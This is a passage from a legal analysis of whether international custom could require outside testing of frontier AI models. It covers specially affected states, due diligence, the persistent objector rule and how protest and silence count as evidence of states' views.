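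Governments disagreed over whose legal opinions are relevant. Israel argued that a state's opinion should count only if the state itself engages in the practice, which would mean that only a few governments could help make a custom about frontier developers. The Commission also considers the opinions of states in a position to react to the practice, so the opinion of a country with no frontier developer would also count if the models affect it.

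Resolutions of the UN General Assembly, or of a summit, cannot create customary law on their own. They may show what states believe the law to be, especially if the text is worded as a statement of existing law and nearly all states support it. Negative votes and abstentions suggest that states do not generally accept the rule as law. A text that "encourages" governments to test AI systems is poor evidence that they have a legal duty to do so.

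Even before it enters into force, a treaty can record an existing custom, shape one that is still forming, or lead to a new one later. In 1985 the ICJ treated the Law of the Sea Convention, which was not yet in force, as of major importance for custom because an overwhelming majority of states had adopted it. But custom is harder to prove when almost every state joins a treaty, because the parties may be following its rules only to comply with the treaty. The best evidence of custom comes from states outside the treaty that follow its rules anyway. If most states joined a global AI pact, it would be hard to show that they also considered its rules binding as custom.

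### States that a rule affects most

In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice required the practice to include that of "states whose interests are specially affected". The International Law Commission calls the participation of these states an indispensable factor. It says nobody could sensibly identify a rule on navigation, for example, without looking at the practice of coastal states and of the states whose flags ships fly. It adds that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's power.

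When the Commission invited comments from governments, the United States and the Netherlands asked it to mention specially affected states in the conclusions themselves, not only in the commentary. Israel and the Netherlands also wanted it to say that the practice of these states weighs more than that of others. China took a similar position and argued that any country, large or small, could qualify as specially affected if it had a concrete interest in a field's rules and actual influence over them. The Commission strengthened the commentary, which had earlier called the participation of these states only "an important factor", but left the conclusions unchanged.

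Critics suspect that the doctrine of specially affected states is a disguised privilege for strong states. Sulaiman (2025), in *Reimagining the SASD*, reports the legal scholar B. S. Chimni's view that the doctrine and the persistent objector rule both mainly serve the Global North. Kevin Jon Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, answers such critics that neither the ICJ nor legal scholars have systematically worked out what makes a state specially affected. He thinks a coherent version of the doctrine would give states in the Global South considerable power over custom.

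The dispute matters for AI because there are at least two ways to choose the states. One is by whether they can engage in the regulated activity. The Arms Control Law blog post *Can Five Treaty Violators and Two Non-Parties Keep a Treaty Rule from Becoming Custom?* (2014) argues for reserving the category for fields in which only some states have that capacity. It denies that nuclear disarmament is such a field, because states without nuclear weapons have also given up programmes to build them. For frontier model testing, any country can require tests before a company sells a model there, so the capacity is less concentrated than the small number of countries hosting developers suggests.

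The other way is to ask which countries would suffer if something went wrong. That could include nearly every country, perhaps especially those with weak defences against cyberattacks or epidemics. The Commission's example of foreign investment suggests that both groups count, because it includes the countries that send capital and those that receive it. By analogy, a rule on frontier AI would have to take account of the countries where companies build the models and those where people use them or could be harmed by them.

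Shelly Aviv Yeini (2018), in *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine*, explains that on the orthodox view a rule cannot form without supporting practice from specially affected states, even if others support it. She cites another scholar's view that one such state does not necessarily have a veto, but several together can prevent a custom from emerging. Nobody has established how many it takes. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts* adds that dissent by these states matters while the rule is forming, because the North Sea test requires them to converge.

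Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. In 1996, the ICJ considered whether custom specifically prohibited their use. The Court found a growing belief among states that it should, but concluded that the tension between this belief and a continuing strong attachment to nuclear deterrence was hindering the emergence of such a rule. Because no such rule existed, the nuclear-armed states did not have to prove that they were exempt from it.

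The same could happen with AI. The United States and China are home to eight of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, if Google DeepMind counts as American. If both rejected a duty to have models tested, the duty would probably never become general custom. Neither would need an exemption, and no other state would owe the duty under custom either. If only France or Britain objected, the rule might well form anyway, and the objector would have to rely on the narrower exemption for persistent objectors. A government that wants to avoid the duty therefore has some reason to look for allies first.

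### Custom within a group of states

The Commission calls custom that binds only a limited group of states particular customary international law, and two states are enough to create it. In 1960 the ICJ found such a custom between India and Portugal, which then held small territories surrounded by Indian land. The custom created a right of passage between these territories for private persons, civil officials and goods.

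Portuguese troops and armed police had no such right, although they too had crossed regularly. Britain, and later India, had required them to ask permission each time. Portugal argued that they had always received it, but the Court found that this made no difference, because nothing obliged India to grant it. A government can therefore grant permission every time for decades without becoming legally obliged to do so.

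A common activity or interest can link the members of such a group even if they are not neighbours, so the states that host frontier developers might form one. If the United States, Britain and France all came to treat outside testing as a duty they owed one another, it could bind those three without binding China.

The test is stricter for custom that binds only a group of states than for general custom, because each member of the group must have accepted the rule. A state can stay out by not accepting the rule, without having to object early and keep objecting. However, going along with the practice for years without comment may count as acceptance.

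### One possible rule put to the test

Take the rule that a state must ensure that outsiders test frontier models before release. Whether it is already custom depends on four questions.

1. **Do states do this, or only companies?** There is some state conduct. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with five developers. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, and China requires many public generative AI services to go through a security assessment before launch. The arrangements that developers make with private evaluators do not count.
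2. **Is the practice widespread and representative?** Hardly. Few governments test frontier models or require anyone else to. The American agreements are voluntary, and the Center has no statutory power to compel testing, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. So the country with the most developers arranges tests but does not ensure them.
3. **Is it consistent?** No. The AI Act allows a developer to do its adversarial testing itself. The Code of Practice asks signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, but signing is optional. The Chinese assessment is largely about prohibited content, whereas the American tests concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
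4. **Do states believe that international law requires it?** No government appears to have said so. The EU acts under its own legislation, and compliance with domestic law is not evidence of opinio juris. Even Trump's description of the White House Accord as morally binding is some way from a claim about international law.

The rule therefore lacks sufficient state practice, and it would lack opinio juris even if the practice were sufficient. The lack of practice is easier to fix. Congress could make testing compulsory, China could extend its assessment to dangerous capabilities, and other governments could refuse market access to untested models. If they all did so within two or three years, there might be enough practice.

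Several kinds of evidence could show that states accept testing as a legal duty. A foreign ministry might protest that another state had breached international law by allowing the release of an untested model. Governments might say in a UN debate that they already had a duty to each other to have models tested, or a legislature might write into a testing law that it was carrying out an international duty. States outside a testing treaty might also follow its rules and give legal reasons for doing so.

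A less ambitious rule might become customary law sooner. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that states usually begin with narrow, practical measures for a new technology rather than a comprehensive regime. It suggests reporting incidents within about 72 hours, similar to practice in aviation and nuclear power. Governments could follow such a rule without agreeing on how to test a model, but they would still have to come to see it as legally binding.

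Advocates of stronger rules do not generally claim that customary law on AI safety already exists. CSIS is describing policy when it calls the measures that recur in American and international texts an "emerging global baseline". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a new treaty, finds that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Those who think states already have obligations tend to derive them from older, more general law.

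### Applying an older duty of care between states

States must already take reasonable care to prevent serious cross-border harm, a duty known as due diligence. The duty covers harm caused by private companies. The Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada concerned a privately owned smelter in British Columbia whose fumes had damaged land in Washington State. In 1941, the tribunal ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, and held Canada responsible.

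Due diligence is a duty to make proper efforts, so a state can meet it even if harm occurs and can breach it by being careless. What counts as proper effort may change as states learn more and adopt better methods, so a common practice can become legally important without becoming a separate customary rule.

Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two pulp mills on the river between them. In its 2010 judgment, the ICJ observed that states had accepted environmental impact assessments so widely that general international law might now require one wherever an industrial project risked significant harm across a border. A state that allowed such a project without an assessment would not have exercised due diligence. However, the Court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law and did not find that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution.

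Testing an AI model before release resembles this, since both are ways to find a danger while there is still time to avoid it. If most host governments came to require outside testing, a government that did not would find it harder to show that it had been careful.

The ICJ returned to due diligence in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The opinion was unanimous, as only four earlier advisory opinions had been, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* summarises the Court's finding that states must protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, including by regulating private actors. The Court also included non-binding standards among those that help determine what due diligence requires.

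Two further findings would matter if the Court's reasoning carried over to AI. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court held that states owe the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment to the international community as a whole, so a country could complain without being the direct victim. The Court also rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their obligations, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reported. By analogy, joining a weak AI treaty would not necessarily release a state from a stricter general duty.

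There are good reasons to doubt that this reasoning carries over easily to AI. An advisory opinion is not binding in itself, and this one concerned the environment, where the duty has a long history and the scientific evidence of harm is overwhelming, but experts disagree about how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe. States have also been reluctant to extend due diligence to computer networks. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace.

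That objection is strong against a new duty covering everything AI might do, but weaker where a model contributes to a familiar kind of physical harm, such as a chemical release that drifts across a border. The older duty does not obviously depend on which tools caused the release. Even then, due diligence would let governments choose how to meet that duty, so a state could argue that strict internal tests, supervised by a regulator, are as careful as outside ones.

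A government that wants to opt out will find it harder to avoid an existing duty than a new custom. Even if it persistently objects to a rule on outside testing, it is still bound by the general duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, which it has probably long accepted. It would have to argue either that the duty does not cover AI or that it is already doing enough to meet it.

### The argument from human rights

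In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden derive a duty to regulate AI from the right to life and the precautionary principle. The right to life requires states to actively protect people as well as not to kill them. They classify the precautionary principle as a general principle of law, a source of international law separate from custom. Their argument therefore does not require a record of states regulating frontier AI.

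Existing cases support the first step. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life in a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including industrial ones, to protect the public. But experts had warned the Turkish authorities about that tip two years earlier, and nobody can yet describe an extinction caused by AI with similar precision.

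The argument relies on precaution to fill this gap, although the legal status of precaution is disputed. The ICJ's climate opinion partly supports this, because the Court treated precaution as a guide to the care that due diligence requires. But that does not create a separate obligation to regulate every grave but uncertain risk.

It is also unclear to whom a state would owe the duty. The main global treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, refers to people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The United States has long read this narrowly, which would exclude most of the people an American model might endanger abroad. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The narrow reading does not defeat the argument in the case of extinction, which would include a state's own population, but it does for a disaster confined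 to other countries.

If the argument succeeds despite these problems, it shows that governments must regulate catastrophic risk from AI, but not that they must require outside testing or any other practice developers have adopted. A government could accept the argument and still reject outside testing, provided it had another credible way to control the risk.

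## How a state can exempt itself from a custom: the persistent objector rule

A customary rule normally binds every state, including those that disliked or ignored it. Conclusion 15 of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions sets out an exception, the persistent objector rule. If a state objected to a rule while it was forming, other states cannot hold it to that rule "for so long as it maintains its objection". The objection must be "clearly expressed, made known to other States, and maintained persistently". Conclusion 15 leaves open whether the exception covers peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

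A state may object to stop a rule from forming, or only to exempt itself. The Commission's commentary gives the example of states that opposed the 12-mile limit for territorial seas while it was emerging. They may have hoped to keep a limit of three, four or six miles for everyone, but at the least they did not want others to enforce wider limits against them. If the custom forms anyway, a state that claims to be exempt has to prove it.

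### The two cases behind the rule

Lawyers usually trace the modern rule to two ICJ judgments, which Yeini recounts in *The Persistent Objector Doctrine*. The name came later, from a 1966 textbook by Ian Brownlie.

The first case began in January 1949, when Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian opposition leader wanted for military rebellion, took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia considered him a political offender and wanted Peru to let him leave safely, but Peru said he was a common criminal. Colombia relied on several treaties and on a Latin American custom that, it claimed, let the country granting asylum decide for itself whether an offence was political. In the Asylum judgment of 1950, the Court found that Colombia had not proved any such custom. It added that even if the custom existed among some Latin American states, Colombia could not invoke it against Peru,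 because Peru had repudiated it by not ratifying the Montevideo Conventions of 1933 and 1939, the first treaties to include a rule on who decides whether an offence is political.

The Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries case of 1951 concerned the lines from which Norway measured its territorial sea. Norwegian patrol vessels had arrested many British trawlers in waters that Norway claimed. Britain argued that under custom a line drawn across the mouth of a bay could be no longer than ten nautical miles. The Court ruled for Norway. It found that some states used the ten-mile limit and others did not, so the limit was not a general rule. It added that the limit would not have applied to Norway in any event, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

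Critics point out that in each case the Court had already found that there was no custom, so it did not need to decide whether a state could be exempt from one. Its sentences about Peru and Norway were therefore side remarks (*obiter dicta*), which carry less authority than the reasons for a decision. The legal scholar Holning Lau makes this point about both cases. Patrick Dumberry makes it about Fisheries and considers Asylum irrelevant because it concerned a regional custom. His objection to Asylum is reasonable, because a custom within a small group binds only the states that have accepted it, and Peru could have stayed out without a rule for objectors.

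The critics are right about what the Court decided, but the rule no longer depends on two remarks. James Green's *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission* cites later endorsements by several courts, including Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 1977 and a US federal appeals court in 1992. The rule has also become stricter. The only conduct by Peru that the ICJ mentioned was Peru's failure to ratify two treaties, which would hardly count as a clearly expressed objection under Conclusion 15. A government that merely stays out of an AI agreement should not expect to be treated as generously as Peru was.

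### What an objector has to do

Green, who spent six years studying how states use the rule, divides it into five requirements.

The objection has to be open, so that other states can learn of it and rely on it. An internal foreign ministry memo does not count. Words are enough, even if the state never does what it claims to be free to do. Green's example is Britain's objection to a ban on reprisals against civilians in wartime. He does not think deeds alone are enough. The Commission is less clear, because its commentary mentions "alternative practice" as a way of objecting. Deeds can still strengthen a verbal objection, and Green cites the legal arguments that the United States submitted in 2005 in litigation over Agent Orange, the herbicide its forces had used in Vietnam.

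The state also has to repeat its objection, although one clear refusal ought to be enough if the rule rested only on consent. Green gives a practical reason for this requirement, which is that repetition shows the state is serious and makes its position clearer to others. Nobody has fixed the number of times a state must object. David Colson, writing as a lawyer at the US State Department, argued that the more isolated a state becomes, the more actively it has to restate its view.

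A state that objects to a custom must be consistent as well as persistent. Green, in *Persistent Objector Teflon?*, describes the case of Michael Domingues, whom Nevada sentenced to death for two killings he committed at sixteen. The United States claimed to be exempt from a customary ban on death sentences for crimes committed by juveniles. It had often defended such sentences, including before the UN General Assembly, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights rejected the claim in 2002, noting that US federal law set eighteen as the minimum age and that the United States had ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention without any reservation to that standard.

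A state may lose its exemption if it acts against its own objection even once. Turkey claimed to be exempt from a customary ban on antipersonnel landmines, but it then agreed with Bulgaria to keep their shared border free of them, which Green believes contradicted its objection. He also accepts that some objectors can stay exempt without being perfectly consistent, citing American objections to a ban on herbicides in war. It is hard to draw a clear rule from these two examples, so a careful government would assume the stricter standard.

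The state must begin objecting before the rule becomes binding custom (or "crystallises"). In the North Sea cases of 1969, Judge Max Sørensen, dissenting, thought that equidistance had become custom and bound West Germany because it had not objected at a decisive stage of the rule's formation. But nobody announces when a custom has formed, so even the most vigilant state, as Green acknowledges, may object too late.

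Finally, the state has to keep objecting after the rule has formed. Mauritania long refused to criminalise female genital mutilation, and some writers considered it a persistent objector to an emerging ban. In 2005 it made the practice a crime. Green later treated this as the end of any exemption, though in an earlier footnote he had still listed Mauritania as a successful objector. A state can give up its objection at any time, expressly or through its conduct, and the rule then binds it like any other state.

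### Which acts contradict an objection

Yeini accepts that an objector must be consistent, but thinks scholars find contradictions too easily. She proposes first asking exactly what the state objected to. A state that denies a duty to do something usually claims to be free to choose, so it does not contradict itself if it then chooses to do it.

For example, the United States has rejected a customary ban on expanding bullets, which flatten when they hit a body. Some scholars argued that the country weakened its claim by declining to buy any, even though its own experts had recommended them. Yeini replies that the United States claimed only a right to use such bullets, not an obligation. She makes the same argument about Hong Kong, which denied that custom barred it from returning refugees to persecution but regularly refrained from doing so. She also disagrees with Green about Turkey, arguing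 that it could clear mines from one peaceful border and still claim the right to lay them on another.

The answer would be different if a state had taken a more absolute position. The United States and Israel, for example, have argued that human rights law and the law of war never apply at the same time. Both have contradicted this objection by voting for UN resolutions on the Congo and Sudan that are based on the assumption that both bodies of law can apply together.

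Yeini's second, more practical reason for her test is that if restraint counted as a contradiction, a government would have to buy the bullets or return the refugees just to protect its legal position. She also asks whether the person or body behind the apparent contradiction represents the state. A prime minister who accepts the rule in a UN speech ends the exemption, but a junior official who does so in passing probably does not. Courts and ministries fall in between, and it matters whether they have authority over the subject and whether their decision changes what the state does.

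Yeini's distinction between "may" and "must" seems logically right to me, but it leaves a problem of proof. Other governments can see that Turkey signed an agreement to give up mines along a border, but they cannot tell whether it did so by choice or out of obligation unless Turkey tells them. She suggests that Turkey could have avoided the dispute by adding a reservation that maintained its objection.

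### State A and a rule on outside testing

A hypothetical case shows how the requirements work together. In year 1, several governments start to claim that international law obliges a state to have outsiders test frontier models before release. State A, where a large developer is based, tells the UN General Assembly that it accepts no such duty and will not be bound if one emerges. It repeats this at a summit in year 2 and in a letter to the other governments in year 4. By the end of year 5, enough states follow the practice and accept it as law to make it a custom. State A restates its objection at a conference in year 6. In year 7, its developer releases an untested model, and State B complains that State A has broken the rule.

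State A can use its record of objections to prove that the rule does not apply to it. It still has the older duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm across borders, so it may have to show that it controlled the risk in some other way.

Suppose instead that State A first objects in year 6. It gets no exemption, because the custom already exists. If it had first objected in the last weeks of year 5, the two governments would probably argue about when the custom formed, and State A would have to prove that it objected in time. A few scholars, including Michael Akehurst, would be more lenient. He would have allowed an objection in the early days of a rule's existence, which might cover year 6, but the International Law Commission does not allow this.

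State A may lose its exemption if it objects on time but falls silent after year 4. A state does not have to keep repeating a well-known position when nobody has challenged it. But if State A's delegates sit silently through the year 6 conference while the other states reaffirm the duty, those states may reasonably conclude that State A has given up its objection. State A would then probably lose its exemption. An earlier version of the Commission's commentary used this kind of conference as its example of an occasion that calls for a state to restate its objection.

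Voting for a rule can damage a state's claim to an exemption more than staying silent. Suppose that in year 4 State A votes for a General Assembly resolution declaring that every state has a legal duty to arrange outside tests. Yeini counts such a vote as a clear contradiction, and most scholars think even one defeats the exemption, though a minority would overlook an isolated lapse. If the resolution only *encourages* outside tests, the vote does no harm, because State A never claimed that testing was a bad idea. State A could also vote for a broader resolution and explain on the record that it rejects the paragraph about a duty.

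Governments search each other's voting records for evidence that an objection was not persistent. In a case about the Chagos Archipelago, Britain claimed that it had persistently objected in the 1950s and 1960s to a legal right of self-determination. Mauritius replied that Britain had voted in 1961 for a General Assembly resolution affirming that right. The tribunal did not decide the point.

In the last variation, State A passes a law in year 3 that makes its developers accept outside tests, but keeps telling other governments that international law does not require this. Under Yeini's test, State A keeps its exemption. It would probably lose the exemption if it declared in the law that it was carrying out an international duty, or if it had previously argued that outside testing was never acceptable, because the law would contradict that argument. The exemption has no practical effect while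 the law is in force, but it lets State A repeal the law later without breaching the custom.

A newly elected government can permanently give up an exemption that earlier governments spent years preserving. Suppose a new government takes office in State A in year 8 and accepts the rule, and its successor wants to object again in year 12. The successor's objection would have no effect, because the rule became binding on State A when the original objection ended, and a state cannot exempt itself with a new objection once a custom exists.

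### Where the exemption stops

Most lawyers think no objection can exempt a state from a peremptory norm. A rule gains this status only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that no state may depart from it. In practice that means a very large majority, so a single state cannot block it. In 2001 the International Law Commission listed seven clear examples, including the right to self-determination and the bans on slavery, torture and wars of aggression. South Africa and Rhodesia objected repeatedly to the emerging ban on apartheid, but other states held them to it anyway.

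People who want a rule to bind every state are tempted to call it peremptory. In a 1987 juvenile death penalty case, the Inter-American Commission accepted that persistent objection would exempt the United States from an ordinary customary ban. In Domingues, a later case, it held that the ban was peremptory, so objecting could not exempt the United States. Green agrees with the moral aim but doubts that states had accepted the ban as peremptory. He thinks the Commission should have relied on the inconsistency of the American objections, which would have been enough to deny the exemption. Advocates of AI safety could make the same mistake by calling a testing duty peremptory because the danger is grave. States would first have to accept the duty as law and then agree that none of them could ever depart from it.

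Lau and the human rights scholar Louis Henkin went further and argued that persistent objection should not work against any human rights norm. This would matter if governments derived a duty to regulate AI from the right to life. Lau reasons that states consented in advance to universal rights when they joined the human rights system, for example by ratifying its main treaties. Green calls this "nonsense", because by the same reasoning a state would already have agreed to every future human rights treaty. A better answer to an objector is often that it has joined a treaty containing the right, because persistent objection does not exempt a state from obligations it has accepted by treaty.

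Customs that formed before a state existed bind it, even though it had no chance to object. Critics cite this to dispute the idea that the rule protects consent, since it protects only states that existed while the custom was forming. AI could put existing states in a similar position. A country with no frontier developer has little reason to object to a testing duty while the duty is forming. If a developer sets up there ten years later, the custom may already bind the country.

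Even a valid exemption can be hard to keep. Australia was one of four countries that voted against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, while 143 voted for it. Green considers Australia a persistent objector to several indigenous rights that were almost certainly not peremptory. In 2009 it reversed its position under political pressure. Australia could legally have kept objecting, but few states can hold out for long against a widely accepted human rights standard. A state that objected to a duty to test AI models might face less moral pressure, at least until an untested model hurt somebody.

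### Whether the rule exists, and whether it matters

Anthony D'Amato claimed in 2014 that no state had ever invoked the persistent objector rule. Maurice Mendelson had written in 1998 that there was plenty of practice and that scholars had not looked hard enough for it. Green takes a middle position. He calls D'Amato's claim demonstrably wrong, and American and British arguments before international tribunals show that he is right. But he concedes that states do not use the rule very often, and he thought the Commission overstated its use in 2016 by describing it as "quite frequently invoked". The Commission changed this to "not infrequently" in its final commentary of 2018.

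A substantial minority of the International Law Commission's members doubted that state practice supported the rule. Green answers that no government whose submission he reviewed objected to including the rule, and that Switzerland endorsed it while noting that it had never used it. The lack of opposition is only modest evidence, weaker than the express endorsements. In its 2018 comments to the Commission, the United States warned that its silence on any part of the commentaries did not mean that it agreed.

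Jonathan Charney and Ted Stein were among those who noticed how rarely states relied on the rule. Charney added that objectors tend to give in to political pressure even when they meet the legal conditions. In 1985, Stein nevertheless expected states to use the rule more. Green believes they have done so this century, whereas Yeini sees no such advance and thinks claims hardly ever succeed. Green and Yeini may be counting different things, since a state can invoke the rule more often without succeeding more often.

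The Grand River arbitration, which ended in 2011, helps explain why the rule rarely decides a case. A Canadian tobacco company argued, among other things, that the United States had a customary duty to consult indigenous peoples before passing laws that substantially affected them. The United States replied that no such custom existed and that, if one did, it had persistently objected to it. The tribunal held that any such duty did not extend to individual investors like the claimants, and never mentioned the objection. Green considers this silence significant because the tribunal did not reject the idea of objecting to a human rights norm. I read less into it because the tribunal had no need to address the point.

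Dumberry's deeper criticism is that a rule is not really custom if states may dissent from it, and that there is no middle ground. He seems to confuse dissent that prevents a custom from forming with dissent that exempts one state from it. When one state dissents, the others may still have enough practice and agreement to bind themselves. A general rule can have an exception, although a rule with many exceptions would eventually stop being general.

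Green's larger defence is that the exemption is useful. A powerful state that would otherwise break a new rule can lawfully stay out, and the others can proceed without waiting for it. The exemption can also give the objector time to adjust, and early objections warn everyone that a new rule may be forming. Yeini is most persuaded by the first two benefits. Both would matter for AI, because a few states host most of the leading developers and could hold up a rule for everyone else. But exempting one of those states might remove much of the rule's value. For example, a testing duty that did not cover the country with the most capable models would not reduce the greatest risks.

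B. S. Chimni thinks the rule mainly serves the Global North and calls it a recent invention to protect Western capitalist powers after the Cold War began. Yeini answers that the idea is much older. In 1721 the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek wrote that a state could refuse to follow a custom on the immunities of ambassadors if it announced this publicly. Green agrees that the idea has old roots but finds no real equivalent of the modern rule before 1945, because the early writers did not require persistence or, in most cases, an objection before the custom formed. Chimni's dating of the rule is therefore more accurate than Yeini allows.

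His claim about who benefits is harder to settle. Peru and Mauritania show that the rule is not only for rich countries. But rich countries tend to have the lawyers and diplomats a state needs to notice an emerging custom early and object to it for years, and the power it needs to withstand the pressure afterwards.

### Leaving a custom after it has formed

In *Withdrawing from International Custom* (2010), the American law professors Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati questioned why an objection has to come so early. A state can often withdraw from a treaty that it negotiated, signed and ratified, but it can never withdraw from a custom, even one it had no part in making. They argued that some customs should allow withdrawal, and that the ban on it was not as old as lawyers assumed. Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a custom bound nations only until they expressly declared that they would no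 longer observe it. Thirty years later, Georg Friedrich von Martens took a similar view but required the declaration to be timely.

This proposal would help new states and states whose interests change. In the invented case, State A could free itself from the rule in year 12 by giving notice. Governments would no longer need to object to every possible rule just in case, so they might be more willing to accept new ones.

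According to the United Nations commentary, there is "no such thing as a subsequent objector rule". Green defends the deadline for objecting because it keeps the law stable and limits the number of exceptions, and he argues that state practice supports it. An early example is a 1903 arbitration between Germany and Venezuela over property that revolutionaries had seized. The umpire accepted that any nation could dissent from a rule of international law, but held that Venezuela could not do so in that case because it had already accepted responsibility for the revolutionaries.

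Christiana Ochoa asks why the proposal would let states leave a rule on child labour but not the bans on slavery and piracy, which are peremptory. Bradley and Gulati can consistently answer that states drew this line themselves by treating only a few norms as peremptory, but that does not make the result more attractive.

The most serious objection for AI seems to be about timing. A state could support a testing duty while its developers were behind, benefit while the duty delayed its rivals, and withdraw as soon as one of its own developers took the lead. A notice period would give other states some warning but would not restore what they had lost. States could avoid this by putting the duty in a treaty and agreeing on the terms of exit beforehand.

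Even without a right to withdraw, states that object late may eventually change an existing custom if enough of them reject it and act differently, but they are breaking the law until it changes.

### Companies, and practices that are not yet law

Conclusion 15 applies only to states. Even if a developer met all five of Green's requirements, publicly rejecting outside testing every year from the moment the idea appeared, it would gain no exemption, because the customary duty would fall on its government. The most it can do is persuade that government to object. Any exemption would then belong to the government, which could give it up without asking the developer.

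There seems to be no customary duty yet to have outsiders test frontier models, so a government that refuses to arrange such tests needs no exemption. It may still want to record an objection, because an objection counts only if it is made before the custom forms. The objection must be to a legal duty. If a government only criticises the drafting of a voluntary code or declines to join a pledge, other states cannot tell whether it would also refuse to be bound if the same practice became law.

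## What protest and silence mean, and what states have said about AI safety norms

A government that wants to stay out of an emerging duty has to tell other governments that it objects, because they may otherwise treat its silence as consent. Lawyers call such an objection a "protest", and they use "acquiescence" for silence that amounts to consent. Governments have said a great deal about AI since 2025, some of it in strong language, but little of it is a protest against a safety practice.

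### What a protest preserves

A state protests when it rejects another state's claim or a rule that other states are trying to establish. A protest can take any form, such as a diplomatic note from a foreign ministry, a delegate's speech at the United Nations, or a declaration that a government attaches when it signs a text. But the person making it must be able to speak for the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so on any subject, and ambassadors and delegates can do so within their posts. Senators and companies cannot, so Meta's criticism of the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 was not a protest in the legal sense.

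A protest mostly serves to keep a state's legal position open for a later dispute, so it can work even if the other side does not stop what it is doing. Since 1979 the United States has run a programme of diplomatic protests against maritime claims it considers excessive, and it sends warships through the waters in question to show that it rejects the claims. Many of the countries concerned still maintain their claims, but they cannot argue that the United States has accepted them.

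### When silence counts as acceptance

Under Conclusion 10(3) of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law. This applies only if the state was in a position to react, which includes knowing about the practice, and the circumstances called for a reaction.

*Third report on identification of customary international law* (Wood, 2015) explains the reasoning behind this rule. Michael Wood was the Commission's special rapporteur on custom, the member who prepares drafts for the others. He distinguishes between a state refraining from doing something itself and a state tolerating what other states do. Conclusion 10(3) addresses the second kind of inaction. France relied on the first kind in the Lotus case of 1927, when it argued that Turkey could not try a French ship's officer over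 a collision at sea because states usually refrained from such prosecutions. The court answered that this restraint would show a custom only if the states had felt legally bound to refrain.

A state may know of a practice, or the practice may be so well known that the state must have known of it. In the Fisheries case, the ICJ thought that Britain must have known how Norway drew its lines, given its large interest in North Sea fishing. No government today could plausibly claim never to have heard of the AI Act. But many governments may know nothing about the confidential tests that another country's agency runs on unreleased models, in which case their silence about those tests has no legal meaning.

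Circumstances usually call for a reaction when the practice affects the silent state's own rights or interests. In 2008 the ICJ decided whether Malaysia or Singapore owned Pedra Branca, a tiny island with a lighthouse. Singapore had investigated shipwrecks around it, controlled visits to it, even by Malaysian officials, and installed military communications equipment there. Malaysia had not objected. The Court awarded the island to Singapore partly for that reason, observing that "silence may also speak" if another state's conduct calls for a response. (It helped Singapore that in 1953 an official of Johor, later part of Malaysia, had written that Johor did not claim ownership.)

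### How Thailand lost a temple by not objecting

The best-known case on acquiescence is Temple of Preah Vihear, which the ICJ decided in 1962. In 1904 France, which then controlled Cambodia, agreed with Siam, now Thailand, that their border in the Dangrek mountains would follow the watershed. Siam did not have the mapmakers to map the border, so it asked French officers to do it. One of their maps put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that the true watershed put the temple in Siam.

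Siam received the maps in 1908. Its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French representative in Bangkok and asked for fifteen more copies for provincial governors. Damrong visited the temple in 1930, and a French official received him there with the French flag flying. A Siamese survey in 1934 and 1935 found that the map and the watershed did not match, but Siam kept using maps that showed the temple in Cambodia. It also negotiated with France about their border in 1925 and 1937 without raising the matter.

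Thailand occupied the temple after Cambodia became independent, and Cambodia sued. The Court ruled for Cambodia by nine votes to three. It held that Siam should have reacted within a reasonable time if it disagreed with the maps, and that it had acquiesced by not reacting then or for many years afterwards.

The case easily meets all the conditions. Siam knew what the map showed, or could have known by looking at it. It had a foreign ministry and several good occasions to object. The map also clearly called for a reaction, because it came from a neighbour and put a famous temple on that neighbour's side of the border.

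Three judges dissented, and some evidence supported them. The Prince's daughter, who had gone with him in 1930, said that Siam kept quiet because protests only gave the French an excuse to take more territory. If that is right, Siam was silent out of fear rather than agreement. The majority was not persuaded, which suggests that a weak state cannot count on a court to excuse its silence.

The Temple case is an imperfect guide to custom because it concerned a border between two neighbours. Wood acknowledges that lawyers borrowed acquiescence from disputes of this kind and that the analogy may not be exact. Siam had to respond to one map from one neighbour, while a state that wanted to respond to every practice that might become custom would have to follow the conduct of nearly two hundred others.

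### Why most silence proves little

Maarten Bos, one of the scholars Wood cites, wrote that states do not have to protest constantly against everything that displeases them. A government may say nothing because it has no view, lacks the staff to form one, has no direct interest, or is about to negotiate trade with the other country. For this reason, Wood accepts only "qualified silence", meaning silence that meets the conditions, as evidence of agreement.

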